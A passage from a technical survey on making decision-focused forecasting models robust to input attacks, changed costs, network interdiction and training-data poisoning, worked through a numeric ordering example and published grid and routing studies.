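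The effect of α depends on λ_f. At λ_f = 0, the margin is 0.80 when α is below 0.9 and zero when α is above it. At λ_f = 1, the margin falls gradually from 0.57 to zero as α rises from about 0.82 to 0.92.

The attack penalty interacts with λ_f even more strongly. Set α to zero and replace the hard limit on δ with a charge of λ_a δ², where λ_a is larger than λ_f so that the attack stays finite. The attacker's best score is then

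(9 − 2λ_f b)² / 4(λ_a − λ_f) − 9b + λ_f b² for a deflated report

(1 + 2λ_f b)² / 4(λ_a − λ_f) + b + λ_f b² for an inflated one

Setting the two equal gives a margin of b = 2/λ_a, which does not depend on λ_f. With λ_a = 10, the margin is 0.2 whether λ_f is 0 or 5, but the attacks are larger when λ_f is 5. The attacker then deflates the report by 0.7 instead of 0.45, or inflates it by 0.3 instead of 0.05. A higher prediction weight rewards the attacker for larger errors, and in this example the larger attacks exactly cancel the weight's effect on the margin.

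A designer who held λ_a at 10 and varied only λ_f would conclude that the prediction term makes no difference, but under a hard limit that term moved the margin from 0.80 to 0.16. The exact cancellation is specific to this example, but changing λ_f generally changes the strength of the simulated attacker, so λ_a needs adjusting with it.

### Putting both terms on one scale

To get a first value for λ_f, the designer can divide each term by its average for a reference model, such as one trained on squared error. The two terms then start at the same size, and the designer can choose a unitless weight. This requires training only one extra model.

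The λ_f that makes the two losses equal in size depends heavily on the reference model. If the reference has no margin, the company's worst cost is 9 and its worst squared error is 1, so λ_f is 9 and the resulting margin is 0.17. If the reference has a margin of 0.80, the worst cost is 1.80 and the worst squared error is 3.24, so λ_f is 0.56 and the resulting margin is 0.65. On clean data, the reference with no margin has zero error, so the ratio of cost to error is undefined.

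Loss terms of equal size can also have very different effects on training. Xu and colleagues compared attacks on the forecaster's inputs with attacks on the parameters of the dispatch problem. Both attacks raised the cost to almost the same level (2,366 and 2,354), but the average gradient was nearly eight times as large under the input attacks. Scaling the terms is therefore best used to choose the range of weights to search.

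### Searching a grid

The most dependable method is to train a model for each combination of weights and measure its cost and squared error on both clean and attacked validation data. Plotting clean cost against attacked cost shows the *frontier*, the set of models that no other model beats on both costs. The designer then chooses a point on it, for instance by estimating how often attacks happen. If the company expects its worst attack on more than one day in ten, the full margin of 0.80 has the lowest expected cost. Below that rate, a margin of zero is best.

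The combined loss is not useful for comparing these models because its definition changes with λ_f. In the ordering example, its worst value is 1.80 at λ_f = 0 and 4.04 at λ_f = 1, so picking the lowest value would always favour dropping the prediction term. Validation should use new attacks that maximise the decision cost and have the same strength for every model.

The search takes a lot of computation. Trying five values for each of three weights requires 125 training runs. At 2 million solves per run, as in the lane-change experiment, the search would take 250 million solves. The designer may also have to repeat the search after changing the network. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, found that the trade-off curve varies with the number of layers and neurons and with the type of network.

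A fine grid can still miss good models. At λ_f = 0, the company could choose a margin of 0.40, which costs 0.40 on clean days and 5.40 under the worst attack. No value of α singles out this margin, because the frontier between margins of 0 and 0.80 is a straight line. The weighted sum is lowest at one end or the other, except at α = 0.9, where all the margins in this range tie and training could stop at any of them. If part of a frontier bends inwards, minimising a weighted sum never selects a model from that part.

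### Capping the prediction error

A limit on one of the quantities can reach those missing points. Limiting the company's clean cost to 0.40 gives the margin of 0.40 directly. To replace λ_f in the same way, the designer sets a cap B on the squared error under attack and minimises the decision cost within it. The training program adjusts λ_f after each round:

new λ_f = max(0, old λ_f + step × (squared error under attack − B))

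The weight rises while the error is above the cap and falls while the error is below it. For the company, a cap of 2.25 allows a margin of at most 0.5. The weight settles at λ_f = 1.5, and the worst cost is 4.50.

In constrained optimisation, a weight of this kind is called the multiplier of the constraint. It normally equals the rate at which the cost falls as the cap is loosened. Here that rate is 3, twice the λ_f that meets the cap. The two differ because a deflated report causes the worst cost, an inflated report causes the worst squared error, and the combined loss allows only one attack at a time. They would be equal if each term had its own attacker.

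An operator can choose a cap in megawatts more easily than a weight in dollars per squared megawatt, and can keep the same cap when electricity prices change. However, the cap has to be achievable. No margin brings the company's worst squared error below 1, so a cap of 0.9 would make λ_f grow without limit while the margin shrank to zero. With neural networks and noisy estimates of the error, λ_f can also oscillate instead of converging.

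### Starting with squared error

The loss weights can change during training. A newly initialised network makes poor forecasts, and the decision loss can then have large, unstable gradients. A common remedy is a *warm start*, in which the network trains on squared error first and moves to the decision loss once its forecasts are reasonable.

In October 2026, Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues used this method for a small grid with a battery, solar panels and car charging (*Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*). They trained one network to forecast demand and another to forecast solar power. After the warm-up, they dropped squared error and trained on operating cost alone. They limited the length of each gradient to 1 and stopped training when the cost on validation days had not improved for 10 passes through the data.

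Over 64 test days, the resulting schedules cost 3.8% less than those from forecasters trained only on squared error. When the researchers cut the capacity of the connection to the main grid from 40 kW to 18 kW, the saving rose to 30.6%. The average error of the demand forecast was higher in both cases, at 2.41 kW and 2.10 kW, compared with 1.95 kW for the squared-error forecasters. With the smaller connection, the network learned to overestimate demand at critical times, which worked much like the company's margin. The premium also appeared with the larger connection, where the squared-error forecasters sometimes gave the cheapest schedule on calm days. The study didn't test any attacks, and its list of training settings omits the length of the warm-up.

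Xu and colleagues added adversarial training as a third stage. They first trained the forecaster on squared error for 200 passes through the data, then on decision cost for 50. The later stages used a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the initial one. The researchers still had to limit the gradients, because the cost can rise sharply when a constraint starts to bind.

A warm start changes where training begins, but the designer still has to choose the final weights. The best margin in the ordering example is the same from any starting point. The starting point can matter in a neural network, though, and switching too early makes the gradients unstable again.

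Ending at λ_f = 0 also lets forecasts drift away from realistic values, which can make the decision worse. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) gives an example with a battery that can buy electricity at 5 and sell it at 10, with trading costs of 4, for a profit of 1. A forecast of 7 and 14 leads to the right trade and has an SPO+ loss of zero. But the market has a price cap of 10, so the operator cuts the second forecast from 14 to 10. The predicted price difference is then 3, less than the trading costs, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing.

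### Balancing the terms during training

*Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) criticises fixed weights because they can't adapt as training progresses. Its method adds gradients of the prediction loss to the updates for the decision loss. The method achieved lower decision losses than the baselines on three stochastic optimisation tasks.

Basic gradient balancing computes the prediction and regret gradients separately and rescales the prediction gradient at every step to the length of the regret gradient. In the two-hour battery problem, the forecast (3, 1) would get λ_f = 0.45 and the more harmful forecast (3, 2) would get 1.61. The prediction weight is highest where the regret gradient is strongest, so the prediction term makes up half of every update even when the decision term is most informative. Where the regret gradient is zero, the rule also removes the prediction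 term, and training stops.

Another technique, from multi-task learning, treats each loss as if it came from random noise of unknown size. The method fits a noise level σ for each loss, divides the loss by 2σ², and adds log σ to keep σ from growing without limit. It needs no grid search, but it suits regret poorly. Once the noise levels have adjusted, minimising the total is equivalent to minimising the product of the two losses, which can be small when only one of them is small.

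For the company, with each loss measured under its own worst attack, the product of the two losses is 9.0 with no margin, 10.7 with a margin of a third and 5.8 with a margin of 0.80. Training therefore ends at a margin of zero if it starts from a small one and at 0.80 if it starts from a large one. Both results are extremes, although the purpose of a weight is to find a compromise.

### Mixing two fitted models

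An older method avoids weighting the losses. *Directed regression*, which Kao, Van Roy and Yan introduced in *Directed Regression* (2009), fits a linear model twice, once by least squares and once by minimising the decision cost on the training data. It then averages the two sets of coefficients:

r = (1 − m) r_squares + m r_decision

Cross-validation picks the mixing weight m between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest decision cost on held-out data. For the quadratic costs in the paper, the held-out cost is a quadratic function of m, so the best value is easy to find without further training runs.

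Under the paper's assumptions, the best mixing weight has an exact formula:

m = 1 / (1 + σ_w² / (N σ_ε²))

N is the number of training examples, σ_w is the size of the random noise and σ_ε measures how much the features missing from the model matter. With σ_w = 5 and σ_ε = 1, m is 0.17 for 5 examples, 0.5 for 25 and 0.8 for 100.

Least squares works better when data are scarce or the model includes every relevant feature, because its coefficients vary less from sample to sample. When data are plentiful and important features are missing, fitting to decisions works better because it puts the unavoidable errors where they do less harm to decisions. In simulations where the model had 50 of the 60 relevant features and 20 training examples, each method alone had about 20% more excess cost than a mixture of the two. With all 60 features, least squares did as well as the mixture.

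The formula assumes that the missing features are unrelated to the included ones and equally likely to point in any direction. Real forecasting data may not meet these assumptions, which is a reason to use cross-validation instead. For data ordered in time, *Directed Time Series Regression for Control* (2012) uses a sliding window to choose the mixing weight, so the model is always tested on a later period than the one it was fitted to.

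Directed regression does not carry over directly to neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two separately trained networks can produce a network that works worse than either. Averaging their forecasts is safer. Kao and colleagues did not consider attackers. To defend against an attacker with this method, a designer would have to train both models on attacked data, then choose the m that gives the lowest decision loss under new attacks on the averaged forecast. These new attacks are needed because an attack that does little harm to either model alone may still harm the averaged forecast.

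## Worst cases over ranges of actions, costs and constraints

In the ordering example, the company could order any amount and knew what each missing or surplus unit would cost. Real companies face minimum and maximum orders, and their costs can change after training. An attacker may also be able to alter the decision problem as well as the model's input. The worst case therefore depends on the actions the decision-maker can take, the costs and limits unknown at training time, and the changes the attacker can make. A model can be fragile to one of these even if it is robust to another.

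### Limits on the order

Suppose the company orders exactly what the report indicates (a margin b of zero), but its supplier accepts only orders between 9.5 and 10.5 units. At a true demand of 10, an attacker who lowers the report by 1 would cut the order to 9 without these limits, costing the company 9. The limits keep the order at 9.5, so the same attack costs 4.5. At a true demand of 12, every report the attacker can produce leads to an order of 10.5, which leaves the company 1.5 units short. It pays 13.5, more than any false report could cost it without the limits.

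| True demand | Worst cost, no limits | Worst cost, with limits | Cost of best permitted order | Worst regret, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 10.5 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 11 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 9 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0 |

When orders are limited, decision cost and regret are no longer the same. The company's cost is highest on the day with a demand of 12, even though the attacker does no harm that day. The attacker does the most harm at a demand of 10.5, where the right order is just within the limits.

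The limits also flatten the loss. Once the forecast is above 10.5, a small change in it leaves the order unchanged, so the decision term has no gradient. This can stop training before it starts. The table shows the worst losses on days with a demand of 10, for different margins:

| Margin b | Worst cost | Worst combined loss at λ_f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
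| 0.65 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 121.5 |

If training uses the cost alone and the margin starts at zero, the margin stays at zero, because the worst cost is a constant 4.5 for every margin up to 0.5. Adding the prediction term provides a slope and moves the margin to about 0.65. The same term then keeps the margin there, although a margin of 0.95 would reduce the worst cost to 0.5.

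A margin of 10 costs no more than one of 0.95, because the supplier's maximum caps the order even when the forecast is absurdly high. If the supplier later accepts orders of up to 15, the company with the margin of 10 will order 15 units to meet a demand of 10 and pay 5. With a margin of 0.95, it would pay at most 1.95. A model trained on decisions can thus depend on a limit that may not last. If the model also predicts the limits, an attacker may be able to leave the solver without a solution, as in the traffic-sign attacks.

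### Costs that may change after training

In this example, orders are again unlimited, but the costs of 9 for a missing unit and 1 for a surplus unit may be swapped by the time the company orders. This could happen if the product became expensive to store and easy to replace. An inflated report leaves a surplus of 1 + b, which can now cost 9(1 + b), and a deflated report leaves a shortage of 1 − b, which can cost 9(1 − b). The larger of these two costs is smallest at b = 0, where both are 9.

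The worst cost and the worst squared error are both lowest at a margin of zero, so the prediction term makes no difference here, and training on squared error alone would give the same margin. A company that kept the margin of 0.80, which was best for the original costs, would pay up to 16.2 after a swap.

Milder uncertainty leaves a smaller margin in place. If a missing unit certainly costs 9, but a surplus unit may cost anything from 1 to s, the best margin is (9 − s)/(9 + s):

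| Highest surplus cost s | Margin b | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |

The worst costs may be very unlikely, which is the objection to planning for them. Suppose the costs are swapped on one day in ten, and the attacker has to falsify the report before knowing whether that day is one of them. A missing unit then costs 8.2 on average and a surplus unit 1.8, and the best margin is 0.64. Planning for the worst case reduces the margin to zero, however rare the swap is.

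### Attacks on the inputs and the solver together

Xu and colleagues included this kind of uncertainty in E2E-AT, the method behind the dispatch costs in the discussion of the clean weight. They distinguish the quantities that the model forecasts from the solver's other parameters, such as generator costs and the electrical properties of transmission lines. Writing p for these other parameters and L for the decision cost, they minimise

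α × Σ L(x, p) + (1 − α) × Σ max over x′ and p′ of L(x′, p′)

The maximum runs over altered inputs x′ and altered parameters p′ together, each within its own budget. For the parameters, Xu and colleagues replace the average cost over random changes with the maximum, which is never lower. The clean term, weighted by α, and the worst-case term both measure the operator's actual cost. The loss has no prediction term, although Xu and colleagues first train the forecaster on squared error.

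They also prove that training has to represent the operator's solver faithfully. If the training program can use any permitted decision instead of the one the solver would compute from the forecast, the training cost is no higher than with correct training, but the operating cost is no lower, because the real solver need not return the decisions used in training.

Their experiment uses a test grid with 14 connection points. A network forecasts the load at each point from weather and calendar data, and the operator sets the generators to meet that forecast at the lowest cost. Once the actual load is known, a second optimisation corrects the mismatch by storing surplus power or, at a much higher price, by cutting customers off. The attacker can shift the weather inputs. In the second optimisation only, it can also change each line's *susceptance*, which determines how power divides among the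 lines.

These are costs on test data, with weather inputs shifted by up to 4% of their range and susceptances by up to 10%. All the adversarially trained models had a clean weight of zero:

| Training | No attack | Input attack | Line attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision cost, no attacks | 220 | 2,366 | 2,255 | 4,288 |
| Squared error, input attacks | 462 | 1,300 | 2,647 | 3,415 |
| Decision cost, input attacks | 429 | 756 | 517 | 802 |
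| Decision cost, line attacks | 227 | 2,456 | 263 | 2,483 |
| Decision cost, both attacks | 385 | 600 | 394 | 609 |

The second and third rows compare adversarial training on decision cost with adversarial training on squared error, a comparison missing from the forecasting game. With the same input budget, training on decision cost led to a decision cost that was 42% lower under attack and slightly lower without one. The test attacks maximised decision cost, which favours the models trained on it, but operators also have most reason to fear this kind of attack.

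Adversarial training on squared error was worse than no adversarial training when the transmission lines changed. Training against line changes almost removed their effect and barely raised the normal cost. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network learns load forecasts that keep the grid's limits from suddenly starting or ceasing to bind, so the forecast does the same job as the company's margin.

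Line attacks can raise the cost even for an operator with a perfect forecast, so a higher cost doesn't necessarily mean higher regret. But a different forecaster kept the cost at 263 under the same budget, so nearly all of the 2,255 was probably regret.

Training against one kind of attack only sometimes protected against the other. In the table, training on altered inputs cut the cost under a line attack from 2,255 to 517, while training on altered lines did not protect against input attacks. The results were nearly the reverse in the smaller experiment, which used 1,000 training samples. Training on altered inputs reduced the cost under a 10% line attack only from 2,044 to 1,929, and training on altered lines protected better against small input attacks than training on altered inputs did. The researchers attribute the reversal to the attack budgets, since the attack with the larger gradients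 dominates training.

Line properties also vary without an attacker, for example with temperature. In the smaller experiment, random changes of up to 10% roughly doubled the cost of the model trained without attacks, from 202 to 397, while the worst changes raised it to 2,044. A model trained against changes of up to 15% cost 214 with unchanged lines, 214 with random changes and 221 with the worst ones. The operator therefore pays 6% more when the lines are unchanged, but is also protected against ordinary variation when nobody attacks.

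The evidence comes from one small grid and one year of hourly data, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. The random split puts neighbouring hours of the same day into both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than forecasting a new year.

### Certifying the worst cost

Xu and colleagues measured these costs with gradient attacks, which can miss the worst perturbation, especially when actions are limited. For example, suppose the company's orders must be between 9.5 and 10.5, with no margin and a demand of 10. A search that starts from an inflated report stops at a cost of 0.5, because the cost no longer changes once the surplus reaches half a unit. Only a search that starts from a deflated report finds the worst cost, which is 4.5.

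A certificate avoids this problem by covering every case. The company's problem has three cases: the minimum order binds, the maximum order binds, or neither does. The highest cost in each case is easy to compute, and the largest of these costs is the exact worst-case cost.

Xu and colleagues do the same for a whole forecaster and its solvers:

1. They write the neural network as a set of linear constraints. Each of its ReLU units is either on or off, and a variable that can only be 0 or 1 records which.
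2. They replace each optimisation problem with its KKT conditions, under which either a limit's multiplier or its slack (the distance to the limit) must be zero. With a 0-or-1 variable z and a large constant M, this condition becomes two linear ones: multiplier ≤ zM and slack ≤ (1 − z)M.
3. They maximise the operator's total cost over the permitted inputs, subject to all these constraints.

The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard solver can find its global maximum by discarding groups of cases that can't contain the worst one. The method requires M to be large enough not to exclude valid solutions. It also requires upper and lower bounds on each unit of the network, which the researchers compute layer by layer.

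The researchers applied the method to only 15 samples because the computation is heavy. The two dispatch problems together have more than 60 variables and 150 constraints, and the network has 500 hidden units. On these samples, the exact attack raised the cost more than a 30-step gradient attack. When the researchers ran the exact attack through the real dispatch process, they got the same cost, which confirms the reformulation. Adversarial training also reduced the exact worst-case cost.

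The costs under attack in the table above are therefore lower bounds. The certificates cover only input attacks, because susceptance multiplies a decision variable and the problem stops being linear when both can change. They also used input budgets of 0.5% and 1%, well below those in the table. Exact attacks take far too long to compute for use in training, and Xu and colleagues leave the development of a fast enough certified method to future work.

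### Training at the price of ordinary learning

Even a gradient attack takes a lot of computation when each of its K steps has to solve two dispatch problems. Xu and colleagues reduce the computation with "free" adversarial training, which gets the gradients for the parameters θ and the perturbation from a single backward pass and updates both at once. It repeats this K times on each batch and divides the number of passes through the data set by K.

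Training then takes as many solves in total as it would without an attacker. Adversarial training with seven attack steps usually takes eight times as many. In the smaller experiment, training made 14 passes through the data instead of 100, with seven updates per batch.

The drawback is that the forecaster changes after every attack step, so it never trains on a perturbation tuned to its current parameters over seven steps. All the E2E-AT results come from this version, which takes less compute, so how much better the full version would do is unknown.

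### An opponent who changes the road network

*Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) studies an opponent who changes the decision problem rather than the model's inputs. An *interdictor*, such as a border police force, first adds delays to a few roads. An *evader*, such as a smuggler, sees these delays but has to predict each road's normal cost to look for the lowest-cost route. The interdictor knows the true costs and the evader's model, and picks the delays that maximize the cost of the route the evader will choose.

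Decision-focused learning can produce a model that chooses correctly until an interdictor adds delays. Suppose there are two routes, and the second is faster than the first by 2w, where w is a feature such as the weather. Any model that predicts the right sign for this difference always picks the faster route, so its regret is zero. Training on the SPO+ loss stops once the predicted difference is at least half the true one, so the model could end up predicting 1.2w. At w = 2, the second route is faster by 4, but the model predicts 2.4. If the interdictor adds a delay of 3 to the second route, that route is still faster by 1, but the model now prefers the first.

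The remedy is to include delays in training. For each example, the program adds delays d to both the predicted and the true road costs, and computes the regret of the resulting route. It then averages this over several sets of delays:

loss = average over d of regret(ĉ + d, c + d)

In the two-route example, this loss is zero for all w only if the predicted cost difference is 2w. Adding the same amount to both predicted costs preserves that difference, so the model still doesn't have to learn the true costs.

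Hartmann and Naghizadeh compare two ways of choosing which roads to delay in training. The first picks roads at random. The second picks the worst roads for an evader who knows the true costs, which requires solving a hard optimisation problem for each training example. Neither method depends on the model's current predictions, so the program can choose the roads in advance. The test is stricter because its interdictor responds to the trained model.

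The first two rows of the table are for a 5 × 5 grid with 40 road segments, and the other two for the road network of Anaheim, which has 914. In every case the interdictor could delay five segments. The road costs were synthetic and, as in the tests of PEAR, harder to fit at a higher polynomial degree. The table gives average regret under interdiction, in percentage points relative to training on squared error:

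| Network and degree | Decision-trained, no delays | Random delays | Worst-case delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 3 | similar | similar | similar |
| Grid, 8 | 13 higher | 3 lower | 6 lower |
| Anaheim, 10 | at least 5 higher | at least 5 higher | at least 5 higher |
| Anaheim, 12 | 100 lower | 110 lower | 150 lower |

On the grid, Hartmann and Naghizadeh found no significant advantage for worst-case delays over random ones. With five delays among 40 segments, random choices cover most of the important roads. Random choices rarely do so on the Anaheim network, and at degree 12 the worst-case delays reduced regret there by a further 40 points.

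Training on worst-case delays also increased regret when there were no delays. On the grid at degree 8, regret was about 2 points higher than with the other decision-trained models. On the Anaheim network at degree 10, it was 6 points higher than with squared error. The researchers recommend random delays as the default and worst-case delays for large networks where the interdictor can affect only a few roads.

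They conclude that training with delays restores the advantage of decision-focused learning, but their results are mixed. At degree 10 on the Anaheim network, the model trained with squared error beat all three decision-trained models under interdiction. At degree 12, the model trained without delays already beat squared error by 100 points, so the advantage had not been lost. Each setting had only five runs.

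The loss on the grid has no prediction term. On networks with loops, the researchers add a penalty when a predicted cost falls below half the true cost, because SPO+ otherwise fails. This penalty is a very limited prediction term. A full prediction term would also discourage the error in the two-route example, since it penalises a predicted difference of 1.2w when the true difference is 2w. The study compares squared error with regret but does not combine them.

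### Errors in the recorded outcome

E2E-AT and the interdiction game both specify what the opponent can change. Three methods from 2026 define the worst case more broadly, without modelling an attack on particular inputs.

In *Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization*, Yamao, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) account for possible errors in the training outcomes. They place a set of plausible values around each recorded outcome and train on the largest regret over that set. A second version of their loss, for conditions that change after training, covers all distributions of outcomes within a set *Wasserstein distance* of the data. This distance measures how far the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. Both versions use Danskin's theorem to get subgradients for training. In their experiments, the method lowered regret and gave more stable decisions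 than earlier robust versions of decision-focused learning.

In the ordering example, suppose the recorded demand is 10 but may be wrong by up to 1. Under the first version, the worst regret of an order u is the larger of 9(11 − u) and u − 9. The order that minimizes this regret is 10.8, which exceeds the recorded demand by 0.80, the same margin that protected the company against false reports.

The two answers agree only because an error in the report changes the forecast by the same amount. If the company forecast demand from temperature, with each degree adding 2 units, a false reading of one degree would shift the forecast by 2. The best margin against that attack is 1.6, with a worst-case cost of 3.6. Minimizing the robust loss would still give a margin of 0.80, because that loss accounts only for the recorded demand, and the worst-case cost would be 10.8.

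Yamao and colleagues define both losses in terms of regret, without a prediction term. They designed the losses for measurement errors and environmental changes, not for an attacker who alters inputs.

### Worst distributions from a diffusion model

*3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) uses a *diffusion model* to search for a harmful but realistic distribution of data. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in many small steps. Older methods often limit the search with a version of the KL divergence that can only give more weight to the kinds of examples already in the data. A Wasserstein limit allows new kinds of examples, but the resulting problem is hard to solve, and the usual approximations can make the predictive model too cautious.

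Training alternates between the generator and the predictor:

1. The program adjusts the generator so that its examples lead to higher decision costs for the current predictor.
2. It keeps the generator's misfit to the real data near or below a cap, using the same rule that adjusts λ_f under a cap on prediction error.
3. The generator produces a new data set, and the predictor trains on the decision cost of those examples.

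The first step uses a reinforcement learning method that makes high-cost examples more probable. It needs the cost of each decision but not the solver's gradient, so flat regions caused by action limits don't stop the search.

The researchers tested the method on computing capacity for large language models. An operator predicts the number of tokens that users will need in each of 28 periods, then picks a capacity between a minimum and a maximum. Too little capacity degrades the service, and too much wastes energy. The predictors trained on Microsoft Azure conversation data from 2023. The seven test sets included coding requests, data from 2024 and mixtures of these. Regret, as a fraction of the best possible result, was:

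| Training method | Similar data | Average of seven sets | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision cost only | 0.130 | 0.363 | 0.683 |
| Added Gaussian noise | 0.095 | 0.292 | 0.564 |
| Wasserstein limit | 0.068 | 0.335 | 0.689 |
| KL limit | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.507 |
| 3D-Learning | 0.052 | 0.164 | 0.314 |

3D-Learning did best on every test set. It reduced regret by 60% even on data that had barely shifted from the training data, so part of its advantage may come from more varied training examples rather than from the search for the worst case. But a stronger search did help. Average regret fell from 0.189 to 0.155 when the program adjusted the last 15 steps of the generator instead of the last 5.

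Wen and colleagues also replaced the decision cost with squared error in the same procedure. Training on decision cost gave a 6.1% better result on average, but it did slightly worse on three of the seven sets, including the one that differed most from the training data. The gap between the two losses is small compared with the gap between 3D-Learning and the other methods, so in this task the choice of training data mattered more than the choice of loss.

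The method has no prediction term, since the comparison replaces one loss with the other. The researchers tested it on inputs with random noise, but not against an attacker. On the noisy inputs, its regret averaged 47% of that of ordinary decision-focused learning. Training took 4,900 seconds instead of 2,100 and used 6.8 GB of GPU memory instead of less than 35 MB.

A realistic distribution also poses a different threat from a false input. The generator produces inputs and outcomes together, and the cap keeps the relationship between them close to that in the real data. If the company's reports have always been correct, the generator may produce days with unusually high demand, but the reports on those days will still be nearly correct. Training on these days gives the company little reason to add a margin, so a deflated report would still cost it nearly 9.

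### The average of the worst regrets

*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) minimises the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) of regret, without generating new data. CVaR lies between the ordinary average and the single worst case. At a level of 0.9, it is the average regret over the worst 10% of examples.

This is equivalent to a game in which an opponent decides which tenth of the examples will count. The opponent's choice can change abruptly during training, so Mandi and colleagues smooth it. Each example gets the weight

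1 / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ/η − 1)))

where ℓ is its loss, η is the loss that separates the worst tenth from the rest, and β sets how sharp the separation is. With η = 6 and β = 5, a loss of 12 gets a weight of 0.99, a loss of 6 gets 0.5 and a loss of 3 gets 0.08. The program multiplies each example's gradient by its weight, and by Danskin's theorem it can treat the weights as constants. The method works with any decision loss, including SPO+, and adds nothing to the cost of making a decision after training.

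For SPO+, the researchers prove that, with high probability, the CVaR of regret on new data is at most the training objective plus an error term. The error term shrinks as the data grow, but it is divided by the share of examples that CVaR averages over. At a level of 0.9, that share is the worst tenth, so the error term is ten times as large as for the average over all examples. The proof covers exact weights computed over the whole training set, not the faster approximation the program uses on small batches.

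With CVaR, it matters whether training uses regret or cost. The two are equivalent when training minimizes an ordinary average, but with CVaR the cost of the best decision affects which examples are among the worst. At a demand of 12, the company with limited orders pays 13.5, which is the least it could pay, so its regret is zero. That day would be among the worst if training used cost, but would have little effect if it used regret.

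Mandi and colleagues give an example with two routes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten, and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a fast tunnel is open. The worst tenth of travel times averages 30 minutes for A and 40 for B, so a driver who wants to avoid long trips picks A. But A has the higher worst-case regret, because it takes 25 minutes longer than B when the tunnel is open, while B takes only 10 minutes longer than A on the other days. Minimising the CVaR of regret therefore selects B, even though it is slower on nine days out of ten and on average. Someone dispatching ambulances would probably prefer to minimise the CVaR of travel time.

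Mandi and colleagues test knapsack, portfolio, shortest-path and energy-scheduling problems, and report large reductions in the worst regrets when some options have rare but extreme costs. The loss has no prediction term, and the benchmarks represent rare costs rather than an attacker.

CVaR can protect against an attack only if the training data contain one. If a tenth of the company's training days have the most harmful false reports, the CVaR at a level of 0.9 is lowest at the full margin of 0.80. If all the reports are correct, every day has zero regret without a margin, so minimizing CVaR gives the company no protection.

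## When the training data are poisoned

A company can check today's report carefully and still order badly if someone has altered the past records from which it learned to use such reports. Training-data poisoning is harder to train against than a prediction-time attack because the attacker acts before the model exists. When the company fits its model to the false records, it builds their errors into the model.

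Suppose the company fits its margin b to an archive of past reports and the demands that followed. Every report was correct, so the right margin is zero. If the company trains on squared error, b is the average gap between recorded demand and report. If it trains on decision cost, b is the smallest margin that would have covered demand on 90% of the recorded days, because a missing unit costs nine times as much as a surplus one. The attacker falsifies some of the recorded demands. The table shows what the company then pays per day, with correct reports:

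| Change to the archive | Squared error | Decision cost | Combined loss, λ_f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand raised by 10 on 5% of days | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Demand raised by 10 on 15% of days | 1.5 | 10 | 1.75 |
| Demand lowered by 10 on 15% of days | 13.5 | 0 | 0 |

When a model is trained on decision cost, inflated demands have no effect on its predictions until they make up 10% of the archive, at which point the predictions shift fully to the inflated values. With squared error, every false record shifts the predictions a little, which is expensive when the margin turns negative. The combined loss limits the damage in all three cases, but larger falsifications still affect the predictions. Lowering the recorded demand by 30 on 15% of days would cost the company 6.75 per day with the combined loss and 40.5 with squared error.

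### A problem that contains the training run

These effects are easy to compute because the company learns only one number. For a neural network, the attacker has to solve a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimisation problem is a constraint on another:

maximise over δ: J(u(f_θ*(x_t)), y_t)

where θ* minimises Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), and every δᵢ stays within its limits

Here x_t and y_t are the input and outcome on the day the attacker is targeting, and L is the company's training loss. In ordinary adversarial training, θ stays fixed while the attacker searches for δ. When the training data are poisoned, θ* changes with δ, so the attacker has to retrain the model to see the effect of each change. If L includes the decision cost, each training run also involves solving a decision problem for every training example.

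Kinsey (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making*, attacks this problem with gradients, in work first published with three co-authors in 2022. The effect of a perturbation on the decision cost is a product of four derivatives: cost with respect to plan, plan with respect to forecast, forecast with respect to parameters, and parameters with respect to perturbation. Decision-focused training already supplies the first three. To get the fourth, the attacker differentiates every step of training. If each step is θ_k = θ_{k−1} − s g(θ_{k−1}, δ), where g is the gradient of the training loss and s the step size, then

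dθ_k/dδ = dθ_{k−1}/dδ − s (∂g/∂δ + ∂g/∂θ · dθ_{k−1}/dδ)

For example, a model might learn a single number θ from a single record y + δ, with loss ½(θ − y − δ)² and a step size of 0.5. Raising the record by 1 eventually raises θ by 1, but the derivative of θ with respect to δ is only 0.5 after one training step, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. An attacker who follows only two steps, as is common to save computation, therefore underestimates the effect by a quarter. In larger models, an attacker who follows too few steps can also get the direction of the effect wrong.

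Kinsey's procedure trains the model from several random starting points, keeps the run with the lowest training loss, moves the perturbations one step along the gradient, clips them to their limits, and starts again. If the victim trains on squared error, each run requires solving only one decision problem, the one for the target day. If it trains on decision cost, a run of 100 passes through 750 examples requires solving 75,000. Each training step then uses the solver's derivative, so the attacker has to differentiate the solver twice. Numerical errors build up from step to step, and the gradients often explode or vanish.

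### Attacks that carry over from simpler models

Kinsey tested three kinds of victim model: a two-stage model trained on prediction error, a decision-focused model, and a network that outputs the decision without a solver. The first task was a synthetic problem with a quadratic cost and linear limits, with 250 or 750 training examples. The second was a portfolio of 50 large US stocks over 500 time steps, using prices from between 2004 and 2017. In the synthetic task, the attacker could slightly alter the input of every training example. In the portfolio task, it altered the raw prices, which changed the inputs, outcomes and estimated risks together.

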